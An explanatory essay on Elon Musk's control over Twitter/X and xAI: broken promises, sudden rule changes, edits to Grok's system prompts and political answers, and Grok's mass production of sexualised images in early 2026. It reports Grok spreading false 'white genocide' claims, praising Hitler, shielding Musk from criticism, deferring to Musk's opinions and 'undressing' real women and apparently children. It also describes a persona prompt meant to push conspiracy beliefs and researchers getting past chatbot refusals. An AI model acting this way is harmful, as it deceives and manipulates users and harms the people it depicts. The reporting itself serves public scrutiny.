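On his first full day as owner, Musk wrote that Twitter would form a "content moderation council" before making any "major content decisions or account reinstatements". He gave no timetable and named no members, as Axios' *Musk* (2022) noted. He said that the members would hold "widely diverse viewpoints", but not that he would follow their advice, so a single meeting would have been enough to keep the promise.

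In early November Musk repeated the promise to civil rights leaders in a closed meeting and invited their groups to join the council, according to *‘Musk either changed his mind or lied’* (Birnbaum, 2022). They heard no more about it. On 18 November he asked Twitter's users whether to reinstate Donald Trump, whom the company had banned after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. More than 15 million accounts voted and 51.8% said yes, according to TheWrap's *Elon Musk Reinstates Donald Trump on Twitter*, and Musk restored the account the next day. The following week he announced a "general amnesty" for most other suspended accounts, after about 72% voted for one in another poll (Fortune, 2022).

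Musk gave his explanation on 22 November, writing that a coalition of activist groups had agreed not to starve Twitter of advertising revenue if he created the council, but then "broke the deal." Invezz (2022) reported that leaders of the groups rejected the accusation.

Part of Musk's account is accurate. On 4 November, 15 days before Trump's return, a coalition of more than 60 groups publicly asked advertisers to stop buying space on Twitter. Accountable Tech's *#StopToxicTwitter Coalition Calls for Corporations to Stop Advertising Buys on Twitter* (2022) attributes the call to Musk's layoffs, which the coalition expected to weaken content moderation. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, joined the call and had also sent someone to the meeting with Musk.

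Musk's public promise on 28 October did not depend on what advertisers or activists did. He first mentioned such a condition 25 days later, after he had restored Trump. If he thought the call for a boycott had released him from the promise, he had two weeks to tell users so. If there was a deal, he had agreed to the council in exchange for revenue, and users reading his original post could not have known that.

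### The account that tracked Musk's plane

Jack Sweeney, a 20-year-old student, ran an automated account, @ElonJet, that used public data to post the movements of Musk's private jet. On 6 November Musk wrote that his commitment to free speech "extends even to not banning the account following my plane", although he considered it "a direct personal safety risk". Twitter suspended the account on 14 December.

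*Elon Musk said he wouldn't ban the Twitter account tracking his jet* (Czopek, 2022) recounts that Musk did not announce the rule @ElonJet had supposedly broken until that evening, after Twitter had suspended the account. The rule banned sharing anyone's location in real time but allowed posts with a slight delay. Sweeney's accounts tracking the jets of Bill Gates, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg stayed up for several hours before Twitter suspended them too (Fortune, 2022). Twitter seems to have written a general rule to justify a decision about one account.

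Musk said that a stalker had followed a car carrying his young son the night before, blocked its way and climbed onto the hood. That could change a parent's mind in good faith, but Musk had already acknowledged the safety risk when he made the promise, and police told The Washington Post that they had found no link between the incident and the tracking account. Gizmodo also described a report that Twitter had severely limited the account's visibility from 2 December, eleven days before the incident. If that report is right, Musk's explanation accounts for the suspension but not the earlier restriction.

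### Suspended journalists and banned links

The next day Twitter suspended more than half a dozen journalists, many of whom had reported on the new rule. Musk accused them of posting "basically assassination coordinates" but offered no evidence. After criticism and two user polls, Twitter restored most of the accounts by 18 December.

That same day, a Sunday, Twitter banned links to Facebook, Instagram, Mastodon, Truth Social, Tribel, Nostr and Post. The company said it would no longer allow "free promotion" of certain competitors, but it did not explain why TikTok and LinkedIn were exempt. Even spelling out "instagram dot com" could lead to a suspension, according to Michigan Public's *Musk asks in poll if he should step down as Twitter CEO* (2022). Paul Graham, an investor who had praised Musk, called the ban the "last straw" and told his 1.5 million followers to find him on Mastodon. Twitter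 suspended him but soon restored his account.

Musk first narrowed the ban to accounts whose main purpose was to promote competitors. By evening, Twitter had deleted both the policy page and the posts announcing it, less than 24 hours after they appeared (Fung, 2022, *Twitter deletes controversial new policy banning links to other social platforms*). The company then asked users whether to adopt the narrower version, and most voted no (Silicon Republic).

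Musk apologised and made a new commitment: "Going forward, there will be a vote for major policy changes."

### Polls in place of a council

A binding user vote could have made Twitter's users a veto player. But Musk chose when to hold a poll and what to ask. He held none before Twitter suspended @ElonJet or banned links, and he could drop his promise of future votes as easily as he had dropped the council.

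Outsiders also could not check the polls. Yael Eisenstat of the Anti-Defamation League objected that nobody knew who had voted on Trump's return. "Yes" won by 3.6 percentage points, or about 540,000 of the 15 million votes. If slightly more than 540,000 "yes" votes came from fake accounts, most real users had voted no. There is no evidence that this happened, but that autumn Musk was promising advertisers that he would rid Twitter of bots.

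Even with an honest count, the poll would not have been a deliberation. Voters could only answer yes or no, whereas a council might have asked what Trump would have to do to be banned again and who would decide.

On 18 December 2022, Musk asked in a Twitter poll whether he should step down as head of Twitter and promised to abide by the result. Of more than 17.5 million respondents, 57.5% voted for him to step down. Linda Yaccarino became chief executive in June 2023, but Musk kept control of the company and could replace her at any time.

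### Which decisions Musk undid

Musk described himself as a defender of free speech, but this did not predict how he would change Twitter's rules. He loosened them by restoring Trump and other banned users, then tightened them by restricting posts about locations and links, which protected his family and his company's business. Independent directors might have told him to let someone else decide whether users could post his plane's location.

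Criticism from people who had supported Musk seems to have mattered more than criticism from opponents. He gave up the ban on links within hours when former defenders such as Graham turned against it. Civil rights groups protested for weeks about the missing council and did not get it. If this guess from a handful of cases is right, fast correction depends on whether the owner respects the people complaining.

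The speed also left Twitter no time to find out how a rule would work before imposing it, and users no time to learn it. The correction to the link ban was as hasty as the mistake, since the promise to hold votes came within hours of the ban.

These four cases all involve Musk during the first eight weeks after his takeover, when he had cut the staff from more than 7,000 to about 2,750. They should not count as separate pieces of evidence about founder control, because his temperament, the upheaval and his voting power all changed Twitter at the same time. Zuckerberg had comparable authority over Meta's speech rules but spent six weeks preparing one set of changes. Control allowed Musk to act as he did, but other controlling founders do not necessarily behave that way.

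### Who could still put pressure on Musk

Twitter's advertisers could withdraw their spending even though they could not vote Musk out. On 4 November he complained of a "massive drop in revenue", and IPG, one of the world's largest advertising companies, advised its clients to pause their spending (Fortune (2022)). General Mills, Pfizer and Volkswagen were among the companies that paused theirs.

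Advertisers helped bring about the council promise, which Musk announced while trying to reassure them that Twitter would not become a "free-for-all hellscape". But they could not make him keep it. Once many of them had left, he had less to lose by breaking it, unless he believed that keeping it would bring them back.

Debt gave Musk another reason to care about revenue. The purchase left Twitter owing banks $13 billion, with about $1 billion a year in interest, according to *Musk blames ‘activist groups’ for major advertisers pausing spending on Twitter*. Banks have no say over which accounts a social network restores, but a borrower that stops paying can end up in bankruptcy, where even an owner with all the votes can lose the company. Apple and Google had a different kind of power because they could have removed Twitter from their app stores.

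Musk could change a rule without the agreement of any of these companies. They could only penalize him afterwards, and only if they cared enough about the rule to act.

European law works more slowly, but promises made under it are harder to abandon. The European Commission opened proceedings against X on 18 December 2023 under the Digital Services Act, which sets duties for online platforms. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million. One of its three reasons was that anyone could buy a blue checkmark, which appeared to certify an account, without X verifying their identity (European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). The fine came about three years after X introduced the paid checkmark, following Musk's takeover in 2022. It equaled about $137 million, or seven weeks of interest on the debt from the purchase.

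X then began to make concessions, agreeing to change its verification system in the European Union, according to Euronews' *Elon Musk's X proposes verification fix to resolve €120M EU dispute, report* (2026). In July 2026 the Commission accepted a plan in which X promised to improve its public archive of advertisements and give eligible researchers free access to public data. Unlike the council promise of 2022, which had no deadline, auditor or regulator overseeing it, this plan must be carried out within six months. X must then submit an outside audit and follow any recommendations the auditors make.

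The plan may still prove too weak. The EU's Board for Digital Services, an advisory body of national regulators, judged the plan insufficient because its audit measures were. The Commission accepted it anyway after clarifying several points, according to the European Commission's *Commission accepts X’s action plan to comply with Digital Services Act* (2026). Musk is also trying to overturn the fine, and the US government has announced it will join him (Law360's *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency Case*). The plan deals with transparency and would not stop X from restoring a banned politician overnight.

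### Promises and policy changes at X in 2026

On 10 January 2026 Musk promised to publish, within seven days, all the code that decides which posts and advertisements X recommends, and to repeat this every four weeks with notes explaining the changes (TechSpot's *Elon Musk promises to open-source X's algorithm in the next few days* (2026)). X largely kept the first promise. PPC Land (2026) dates the announcement of the release to 20 January, three days late, while BeInCrypto's *X Algorithm Repo Sits at One Commit 4 Months After Open-Source Promise* dates the release itself to 17 January.

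X did not publish the monthly updates it had promised. Four were due by mid-May, but BeInCrypto found that the code had not changed since its launch. Critics also complained that X had left out the model's weights, which outsiders need to reproduce its rankings. Musk announced a new version on 15 May, in a post quoted by Glitchwire. Because the promise required continuing work, it could lapse without anyone at X approving a reversal.

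That March, by contrast, Musk stopped a sudden change to creators' pay. Nikita Bier, X's head of product, had announced that payments would give more weight to views from a creator's home region, to discourage people abroad from chasing American or Japanese audiences. The change was due to start on 26 March, a day after the announcement. Creators outside the United States objected, and within hours Musk wrote that X would pause it "until further consideration" (Net Influencer's *Elon Musk Halts X Plan to Prioritize Local Impressions*). His control protected creators from a rule introduced with almost no notice, but it also meant they could learn little from Bier's announcement about what X would do.

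X gave creators much more notice in August, when it said it would replace the revenue-sharing programme with rewards for original content. They had about a month to prepare, as the old programme would run until 7 September, according to *X is replacing revenue sharing with a new original content rewards program* (Moon, 2026).

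## How Grok's political answers were changed

Changes to Grok are harder to notice than Elon Musk's rule changes at Twitter, which users could see when an account was suspended or a link was blocked. Grok words its answers differently each time, and nobody can look up what it would have answered last week. Before he founded xAI, Musk said he wanted AI free of political bias, an aim too broad for anyone to show that he abandoned it on a particular day. In May 2025, xAI made the much more specific commitment to let the public see every change to the instructions behind Grok's answers.

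### Three ways to change an answer

The fastest way to change a chatbot's political answers is to edit its system prompt, the text that the company's software puts in front of each user's message. The model responds to both together, so one new sentence about distrusting newspapers can affect its answers on thousands of subjects. Lucas Hansen, a programmer who co-founded the AI nonprofit CivAI, explained that a new prompt can quickly change a chatbot's behaviour without a full update of the model (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*). Outsiders can read the prompt only if the company publishes it or the chatbot repeats it to a user.

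A company can also influence which sources its chatbot uses. Grok can search the web and X, then base its reply on the pages it finds. xAI can choose which sites the search covers, or use the prompt to tell the model which sources to distrust. Users can see the links in an answer, but not the pages that the search ranked too low to use.

Further training is usually the slowest way to change a model's answers and the hardest to see. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A model first learns from a huge collection of text, and the developer then trains it on questions paired with good answers. Next, the model writes several answers to each of many thousands of prompts, and people rank them. Further training makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer that ranked highly.

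The owner's preferences can enter a model through the instructions given to the people who label its training data. xAI told these workers to mark examples of "woke ideology", according to internal documents seen by Business Insider and described in *Grok’s Fixation on South Africa* (2025). xAI also told them to avoid what it called "social phobias", such as racism and antisemitism.

| Method | Usual time to take effect | What outsiders can see |
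|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Minutes or hours | The text, if the company publishes it or it leaks |
| Search sources | Minutes to days | The links in an answer |
| Further training | Days to months | Different answers, with no explanation |

Developers can also filter answers before users see them. Timoneda points out that outsiders usually cannot tell which of these steps produced a given answer.

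### Two changes that xAI blamed on employees

In February 2025, users on X learned from Grok's replies that it had an instruction to ignore "all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". xAI withdrew the instruction and attributed it to an employee.

Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, gave the company's explanation in a post he later deleted, which Willison reproduces in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. Babuschkin wrote that the employee had thought the change would help and had made it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He added that xAI deliberately left its prompts unprotected so users could see what it was asking Grok to do.

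If Babuschkin's account is right, Grok started shielding Musk from criticism without an order from him, because an employee guessed that an instruction to do so would help and had enough access to add it. Openness worked as a check in this case, since users found the instruction and xAI removed it.

On 14 May, Grok began inserting false claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. xAI said in a statement quoted by IT-Online that an unauthorised change to the prompt had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said that someone had got around its review process, but it did not name the person or publish the wording of the change.

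Grok told users it had been instructed to treat the claim of genocide in South Africa as real, but chatbots often make up explanations of their own behaviour. When a user later asked how many Jews the Nazis had killed, Grok expressed doubt about the figure of six million. xAI blamed the same unauthorised change. Its explanation is hard to assess without the text of that change, because an instruction about South Africa would not obviously affect an answer about the Holocaust.

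In its statement, published late on 15 May, xAI made three pledges:

- It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on "every prompt change that we make to Grok".
- It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review.
- It would set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock and respond to problems that automated systems missed.

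### The "politically incorrect" instruction

In June 2025, a user complained that Grok was too progressive after it answered that right-wing violence in America "tends to be more deadly". Several studies support that answer, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers* (2025). Musk accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it.

Musk announced on 4 July that xAI had improved Grok "significantly". That weekend, according to PolitiFact, the company added instructions to Grok's published prompt to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims that it could substantiate.

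On 8 July, Grok praised Adolf Hitler in replies on X and called itself "MechaHitler". It repeated one trope popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour, according to US senators' *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and began deleting posts. The company also said it had taken steps to block hate speech before Grok could post it.

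Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". The company's fuller explanation came late on 11 July, in an apology that Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, a code update had accidentally added old instructions that xAI no longer meant to use. Staff ran experiments to find out which lines had caused the trouble, and they identified three:

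1. Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".
2. It should understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply.
3. It should reply like a human and keep the conversation engaging.

xAI concluded that these lines made Grok echo the views already in a thread, including hateful ones, when it should have refused or answered responsibly.

This account fits the timing, since the worst posts came within a day of the update, and it agrees with Musk's remark about compliance. But Engadget noted that some of the Nazi references appeared without prompting from users, which is harder to explain as an echo. xAI also withdrew the published "politically incorrect" instruction for a few days, although its apology had blamed different text. The company may have suspected that both sets of instructions contributed, or it may only have been cautious.

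Before the apology, Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, suggested a different cause. Ringer thought X users were probably seeing an early release of Grok 4, the next model, according to *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments* (2025), a news report carried by Value the Markets. If so, a real fix would require retraining, and new prompts and filters would be "Band-Aids". xAI's experiments, which only xAI could run, point to the prompt instead.

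The "politically incorrect" instruction was back in the prompt by 15 July. In nine days xAI had added it, withdrawn it and restored it.

### Grok 4 looked up Musk's opinions

xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July, and users soon noticed it searching for Musk's posts before it answered contentious questions. SpaceDaily carried a report by the news agency AFP on two examples. Asked for a one-word answer on whom it supported in the conflict between Israel and Palestine, Grok reviewed what Musk had posted on the subject. Asked about the election for mayor of New York, it studied the polls and then turned to Musk's posts. It noted that he had not recently mentioned the race, and warned that one candidate's plan for a $30 minimum wage "could conflict with Elon's vision".

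In AFP's own tests, Grok did not cite Musk in most cases. He came up only with certain questions.

xAI's explanation, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), was that the model's reasoning began from the premise that an AI has no opinions. Because the model also had the information that xAI had built it, it searched for what xAI or Musk had said and aligned its answer with that. According to this account, nobody had written an instruction to consult him. A similar fault appeared when users asked Grok 4 for its surname. It had none, so it searched the internet, found the jokes about the previous week's scandal and answered "MechaHitler".

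xAI corrected both faults by editing the prompt, and published the edits. Grok's answers now had to come from "independent analysis", not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. This reduced Musk's influence over Grok's answers, at least in principle.

### What the New York Times measured

Later in 2025, The New York Times published a study of how Grok's politics had shifted between May and July. Its reporters asked Grok 41 political questions from NORC, a survey research organisation at the University of Chicago. They used Grok's API, which lets other software send questions directly to the model. They supplied one of xAI's system prompts from earlier in the year with each set of questions, which let them recreate older behaviour and compare versions that had been live weeks apart.

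eWeek's *Elon Musk's AI Chatbot Struggles to Provide Neutral Political Answers* (2025) reports on an analysis of thousands of answers. Asking the same question repeatedly matters because a chatbot's answers can vary by chance.

The Decoder reports how the answers changed as xAI edited the prompt:

| Prompt | What the reporters found |
|---|---|
| 16 May | Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer "without neutral statistics" |
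| 6 July | With the "politically incorrect" instruction, Grok answered that the data associated the left with more violent incidents |
| 8 July | Grok answered that the number of genders was "potentially infinite" |
| 11 July | With an instruction not to "blindly trust" mainstream media, Grok called that idea "subjective fluff" and answered that there were two |

xAI's first update after the antisemitic posts moved Grok's answers significantly to the left, but another update reversed this within days, according to heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk’s recent "corrections"* (2025).

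By 11 July, more than half of Grok's answers to 41 questions had moved to the right, particularly those about government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData. These figures don't measure how far each answer moved.

The leftward answers suggest that prompts give only imprecise control over a model's politics. On 13 July, Musk gave his own explanation for why Grok was hard to change. Maginative quotes him complaining that the internet contained a "vast mountain" of left-wing nonsense and a much smaller one from the right. Models first learn from internet text, and a sentence in a prompt may not be enough to override it on subjects where the text leans strongly one way. This could explain why some answers stayed on the left, but not why any moved further left.

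The reporters also tested a version of Grok that xAI sold to businesses without the instructions used on X. Its answers to the same questions were much more neutral, and similar to those of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. This is the study's best evidence that the slant on X came from xAI's editorial choices, because the business version should have leaned the same way if training had been the main cause.

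The method measures only the effect of the published prompts, but the version of Grok on X could also search, and xAI replaced the underlying model on 9 July. The reporters also could not recreate the accident of 7 July from the published record, which omits the old instructions that xAI blamed.

The clearest example of Musk's influence is Grok's answer to a user who asked it to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok first named misinformation and disinformation. Musk called the response "idiotic" and promised to fix it by morning. The next day, Grok answered the same question with low fertility rates, a concern Musk often raises. WVPE's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts the exchange.

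The new answer matched Musk's views so closely that chance is an unlikely explanation. Staff could perhaps have reviewed the change overnight, but they could hardly have tested its effects on other subjects. They already knew which answer Musk wanted removed.

### Later versions

Grok did not always favour the right after Musk's fixes in July 2025. That November, the conservative outlet PJ Media (2025) complained that it was recommending Democrats. A user had shown Grok a sample ballot for Virginia, and it advised voting for the whole Democratic ticket. When the outlet's writer shared part of a California ballot, Grok advised voting for a measure backed by the state's Democratic governor. This evidence consists of only a few screenshots.

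Timoneda's 2026 audit found a change between two later tests, one of Grok 3 in February and one of Grok 4.3 in July. Scripted users revealed their politics through small talk, asked Grok about abortion and then pressed it twice for a direct answer, in 50 conversations for each political identity. An AI judge scored each answer from 0 (banned in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

Grok 3 tended to agree with whoever was asking. When it took a position, its answers averaged 9.2 with strongly liberal users and 1.9 with moderate conservatives. Grok 4.3 stopped agreeing with liberals, giving them answers that scored between 3.9 and 4.7, but it still gave strong conservatives answers close to their own view, at 0.8. Moderate conservatives received less restrictive answers than before, averaging 3.6, so the overall move to the right came from its changed answers to liberals.

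A simple average would hide most of this. Grok 4.3 declined to take a position in 85% of its answers on abortion. If an auditor scored each refusal as a neutral 5 and the other answers averaged 2, the overall score would be 4.55, which looks moderate. With refusals scored this way, the two versions in Timoneda's comparison averaged 5.10 and 4.72.

Grok 4.3 scored 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus on climate change when users revealed no views, and 6.78 when they were strongly sceptical. The climate scientist Andrew Dessler had earlier noticed Grok 3 repeating arguments against climate science that previous versions had not used, according to Scientific American's *Elon Musk’s Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* (2025).

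Timoneda observes that the change on abortion matches Musk's public views, but that outsiders cannot tell whether xAI intended it. It could be a side effect of training for another purpose.

In a larger test on 21 October 2026, shortly before the US midterm elections in November, the research group Convovo, working with Tapan Parikh of Cornell University, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol to name one candidate to vote for in each of 479 races. They asked each model three times per race, with web search on and an instruction not to evade the question.

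*AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) reports that Grok chose a Republican in 952 of 1,437 answers, or 66%, and refused to choose in 375. Headlines reported that Grok chose Republicans in 92% of races, but that figure counts only the 1,038 answers that named a Democrat or a Republican. By the same measure, GPT chose Democrats 97% of the time.

The sources Grok cited help to explain its result. According to Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026), Grok cited X in 41% of answers, a conservative Christian voter guide in 39%, and the website of Turning Point Action, a conservative campaign group, in 23%. It also used non-partisan sites such as Ballotpedia. When the researchers turned search off in a test of 30 races, Grok refused to choose in 27 and picked Democrats in the other three. GPT still chose the Democrat in 24 of the 30.

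Parikh concluded that GPT's preference was mostly in its weights, while Grok's depended on its search terms and sources. That reading is reasonable, although training can also teach a model what to search for. Grok's prompt may have mattered too, since each request to Grok included about 1,240 tokens (roughly 900 words) that the researchers had not written and could not read.

Both companies' consumer apps refused the same question, and OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect ordinary use of ChatGPT. But Parikh got past the refusals with simple prompts. IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) also reports that GPT often relied on Wikipedia and news outlets with OpenAI content deals.

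OpenAI has no controlling founder, and its model was even more one-sided than Grok. A strong political lean is therefore poor evidence that an owner ordered it. The result also makes Musk's complaint that chatbots lean left more credible, even if his fixes often moved Grok towards his own opinions.

### Musk's part in each change

| Change | Musk's role |
|---|---|
| February 2025: ignore sources critical of Musk and Trump | Unknown; xAI blamed an employee |
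| 14 May 2025: claims about South Africa | Unknown; xAI blamed an unnamed employee |
| 6 July 2025: distrust the media, allow "politically incorrect" claims | Musk stated that he would change Grok; who chose the wording is unknown |
| 7 July 2025: old instructions restored | Unknown; xAI called it an accident |
| July 2025: new answer on the greatest threat to the West | Stated by Musk |
| July 2025: searches for Musk's posts | Unknown; xAI described it as unintended |
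| 11 and 15 July 2025: further prompt changes | Reported; the Times linked some changes to Musk's complaints |
| 2026: Grok 4.3 on abortion, Grok 4.7 on elections | Unknown |

Musk took responsibility in advance for changes he wanted, while xAI blamed the embarrassing ones on employees, old code or the model. This account may be accurate, but a company that wanted to protect its owner would give the same one, and no court documents or named witnesses have confirmed or contradicted it.

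Even Musk's promises to fix Grok's answers do not show whether he chose the new instructions or left that to staff. Quiroz-Gutierrez wrote in July 2025 that it was unclear whether Musk was driving the changes to the prompt.

### Whether xAI kept its May pledges

xAI did begin to publish its prompts, and this had real effects. Reporters found the "politically incorrect" instruction within days because it was public, and the Times could not have run the same study without the old versions. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that by November the collection covered Grok 4, Grok 3, the Grok account on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds to requests from outside developers. The institute found no such disclosure from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba for their leading models.

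But xAI had promised to publish every change, and it broke that promise within eight weeks. Willison searched the published history for the line about offending the politically correct and did not find it. The line may date from before May, when xAI was not yet publishing prompts, but restoring it on 7 July was still a change to Grok's instructions. Willison also pointed out that staff updated the public collection by hand, and recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live.

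Other instructions became public by accident. 404 Media's *Grok Exposes Underlying Prompts for Its AI Personas* (2025) reported that Grok's website was revealing the prompts for its characters. One prompt instructed a character to convince users that a secret global cabal controlled the world.

At the end of May 2026, SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks xAI's public collection of prompts, listed the collection's last update as six months old. xAI had probably stopped publishing some or all of its changes, since in July 2025 it had changed the prompts several times in ten days, though it may have made no changes in those six months. If it did stop publishing them, the pledge lapsed without an announcement, as did Musk's promise of monthly updates to X's recommendation code.

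The pledge on review is harder to judge. The 7 July accident came through what xAI called an "upstream code path", so a check on edits to the prompt itself might not have caught it. If someone reviewed the update, they missed its effect. The pledge covered changes by "employees" and left open whether a reviewer could refuse a change that Musk wanted, and reviewers who work for him are unlikely to have an independent veto.

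xAI noticed the antisemitic replies on the morning of 8 July. It disabled Grok 16 hours after the update went live, which puts the shutdown at about 3 p.m. Pacific time, at least three hours after the company noticed the problem. There is no public record of how many people were on the monitoring team or whether they had the authority to switch Grok off.

Even a complete record of prompts would show when the wording changed but not who asked for the change, who approved it or whether anyone objected. It would also leave out the ranking of search results and the instructions for people who rate training answers. Outsiders also have to trust that the published text is the text in use. The hidden tokens in Convovo's test may have been an updated version of the additions that xAI published in 2025, but the researchers could not check.

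*Don't Change My View* (2025) proposes a method for detecting ideological changes to a system prompt from a model's answers alone. One experiment compared xAI's published Grok 4 prompt with a copy altered to favour a conservative Christian worldview. The results suggest that the method works on long, realistic prompts, although the experiment used only one such pair.

An auditor using this approach needs answers from before the change. xAI no longer lets anyone query Grok 3, so Timoneda could compare the two versions of Grok only because he had saved the earlier conversations.

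## Loosening and restoring limits on Grok's sexual images

xAI relaxed Grok's limits on sexual content during 2025, according to former employees, and restored some of them in two steps, five days apart, in January 2026. Over 11 days around the new year, Grok made an estimated three million sexualised pictures, many of real women and some of children. When Grok's political answers changed, outsiders usually had to guess who had wanted the change and why. The sexual images appeared in public and governments in Asia and Europe reacted within days, so each concession by Musk's companies can be set beside the pressure they were under at the time.

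### How the limits came down

After Musk left his government post in May 2025, he was constantly at xAI's offices. He repeatedly promoted in meetings a new measure of success called "user active seconds", which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, a Washington Post investigation by Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin. The investigation draws on internal documents and more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some unnamed.

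A measure like this reflects some of the drawbacks of a safety rule and none of its benefits. If Grok refuses a request and the user leaves, the lost seconds lower the score. But the score leaves out the harm to a woman whose photograph a stranger has altered, because she is not the one using Grok.

xAI also changed how it trained the model. It had originally told staff who review training material to skip sexual content, so that Grok would not learn to make it. In spring 2025, some weeks before Musk left government, the company asked reviewers to sign a waiver accepting exposure to such material. By summer, one person who worked on the image generator understood that labelling AI-made nudes was now acceptable. The same person estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of requests to "undress" someone, which is one employee's impression and not a count. The waiver came before Musk's return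 to the office, so the loosening did not begin with it, although he already controlled the company.

Musk himself promoted the racier Grok, posting in August 2025 that a "spicy mode" had helped earlier technologies such as VHS succeed, according to Gold's CNN report, *Elon Musk’s xAI under fire for failing to rein in ‘digital undressing’*. xAI's acceptable use policy was stricter than its practice, banning pornographic depictions of real people and any sexualisation of children. The policy may not have covered the most common requests, though, because a picture of a woman in a bikini is not obviously pornographic.

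Safety teams at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could let users make illegal sexual images of children or celebrities, Siddiqui and colleagues report. They struggled to find out which team at xAI to contact. X usually screened for child abuse images by comparing pictures with a database of known ones, so a picture that Grok had just altered would not match. Users complained too, and in June 2025, about six months before the scandal, a post about Grok undressing women drew more than 27 million views.

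### A small safety team and three departures

xAI's AI safety team consisted of two or three people for most of 2025, while OpenAI and other rivals had dozens. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, contrasts that figure with an estimated 83.5 million monthly users at the end of the year, or at least 28 million for each member of the team. The comparison is slightly unfair, because the team's job was to prevent major harms such as users building cyberweapons. A small group of senior employees looked after product safety and Grok's behaviour.

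In the weeks before the scandal, Musk met staff from several xAI teams and "was really unhappy" about restrictions on Imagine, the image and video generator, according to one of Gold's unnamed sources. Around the same time, three senior employees announced that they were leaving:

- Vincent Stark, the head of product safety
- Norman Mu, who led a team working on safety in Grok's later training and reasoning
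- Alex Chen, who led the training of Grok's personality and behaviour

Neither the Post nor CNN reports why the three left. The Post dates the announcements to early December, but CNN gives no exact date for the meeting, so they may have decided to leave before it. The timing therefore does not prove that they left because of the meeting or that Musk pushed them out.

Whatever the cause, they left at a bad time. In December xAI built its editing tools into X, so anyone with an account could have Grok alter a picture. The Information had reported in November that X had also laid off half of an engineering team that worked partly on trust and safety.

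### How many images Grok made

In late December users found that if they tagged Grok under someone else's photograph and asked it to change the person's clothes, it would post the result publicly. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI-generated content, thinks the trend may have begun with adult performers who wanted marketing pictures of themselves. Almost immediately, other users made the same requests about women who had not consented. Musk joined in by reposting bikini pictures of himself and Bill Gates.

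Three sets of researchers tried to measure what followed. Gold reports the work of AI Forensics, a European non-profit. *Lawmakers and victims criticize the choice to limit Grok’s AI image generation* (Nolan, 2026) describes a count by Genevieve Oh, who studies deepfakes. The Post published an estimate by the Centre for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group.

| Researchers | Period | Method | Result |
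|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | Random sample of over 20,000 images, plus 50,000 requests | 53% of images of people showed underwear, bikinis or similar; 2% of images showed people who looked 18 or younger |
| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours in early January | Analysis of images the Grok account posted on X | About 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour, 85% of all its images |
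| Centre for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Estimate for the whole period | 3 million sexualised images, of which 23,000 appeared to show children |

The Centre's estimate is equivalent to about 273,000 sexualised images a day, and Oh's count to about 161,000. Oh's count covers a single day, and the two may define "sexualised" differently. Oh found that the five other leading sites for sexual deepfakes averaged 79 new undressing images an hour, so Grok's output was about 85 times as large. That ratio probably overstates the difference, because Grok's total included images that were only suggestive.

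In their figures on children, AI Forensics counted everyone who looked 18 or younger, whatever they were wearing, while the Centre counted only sexualised pictures. Both had to judge age by appearance. Musk responded that he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok". His statement does not contradict either estimate, because a picture can sexualise a child without showing the child naked.

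### The retreat in January 2026

Musk first put the responsibility on users. By 3 January he had warned that anyone using Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. X's safety account repeated that X removed illegal material and suspended the accounts responsible, but neither statement limited the images Grok would generate.

By then or shortly afterwards, India's technology ministry had ordered X to review Grok. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, contacted X on 5 January and gave it until 9 January to explain itself, according to RTTNews' *UK's Ofcom Launches Probe Into X Over Online Safety Concerns*. The sequence then ran as follows:

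| Date | Governments and regulators | Musk's companies |
|---|---|---|
| 5 January | Ofcom contacts X; a European Commission spokesman calls the images illegal | No new limit |
| 8 January | The Commission orders X to keep all its documents about Grok | No new limit |
| 9 January | Ofcom's deadline; Britain's prime minister is open to banning X; India, Malaysia and France are investigating | Only paying users can make or edit images with Grok on X |
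| 12 January | Ofcom opens a formal investigation | No new limit |
| 14 January | Ofcom's investigation continues | Grok's account on X stops editing real people into revealing clothing |

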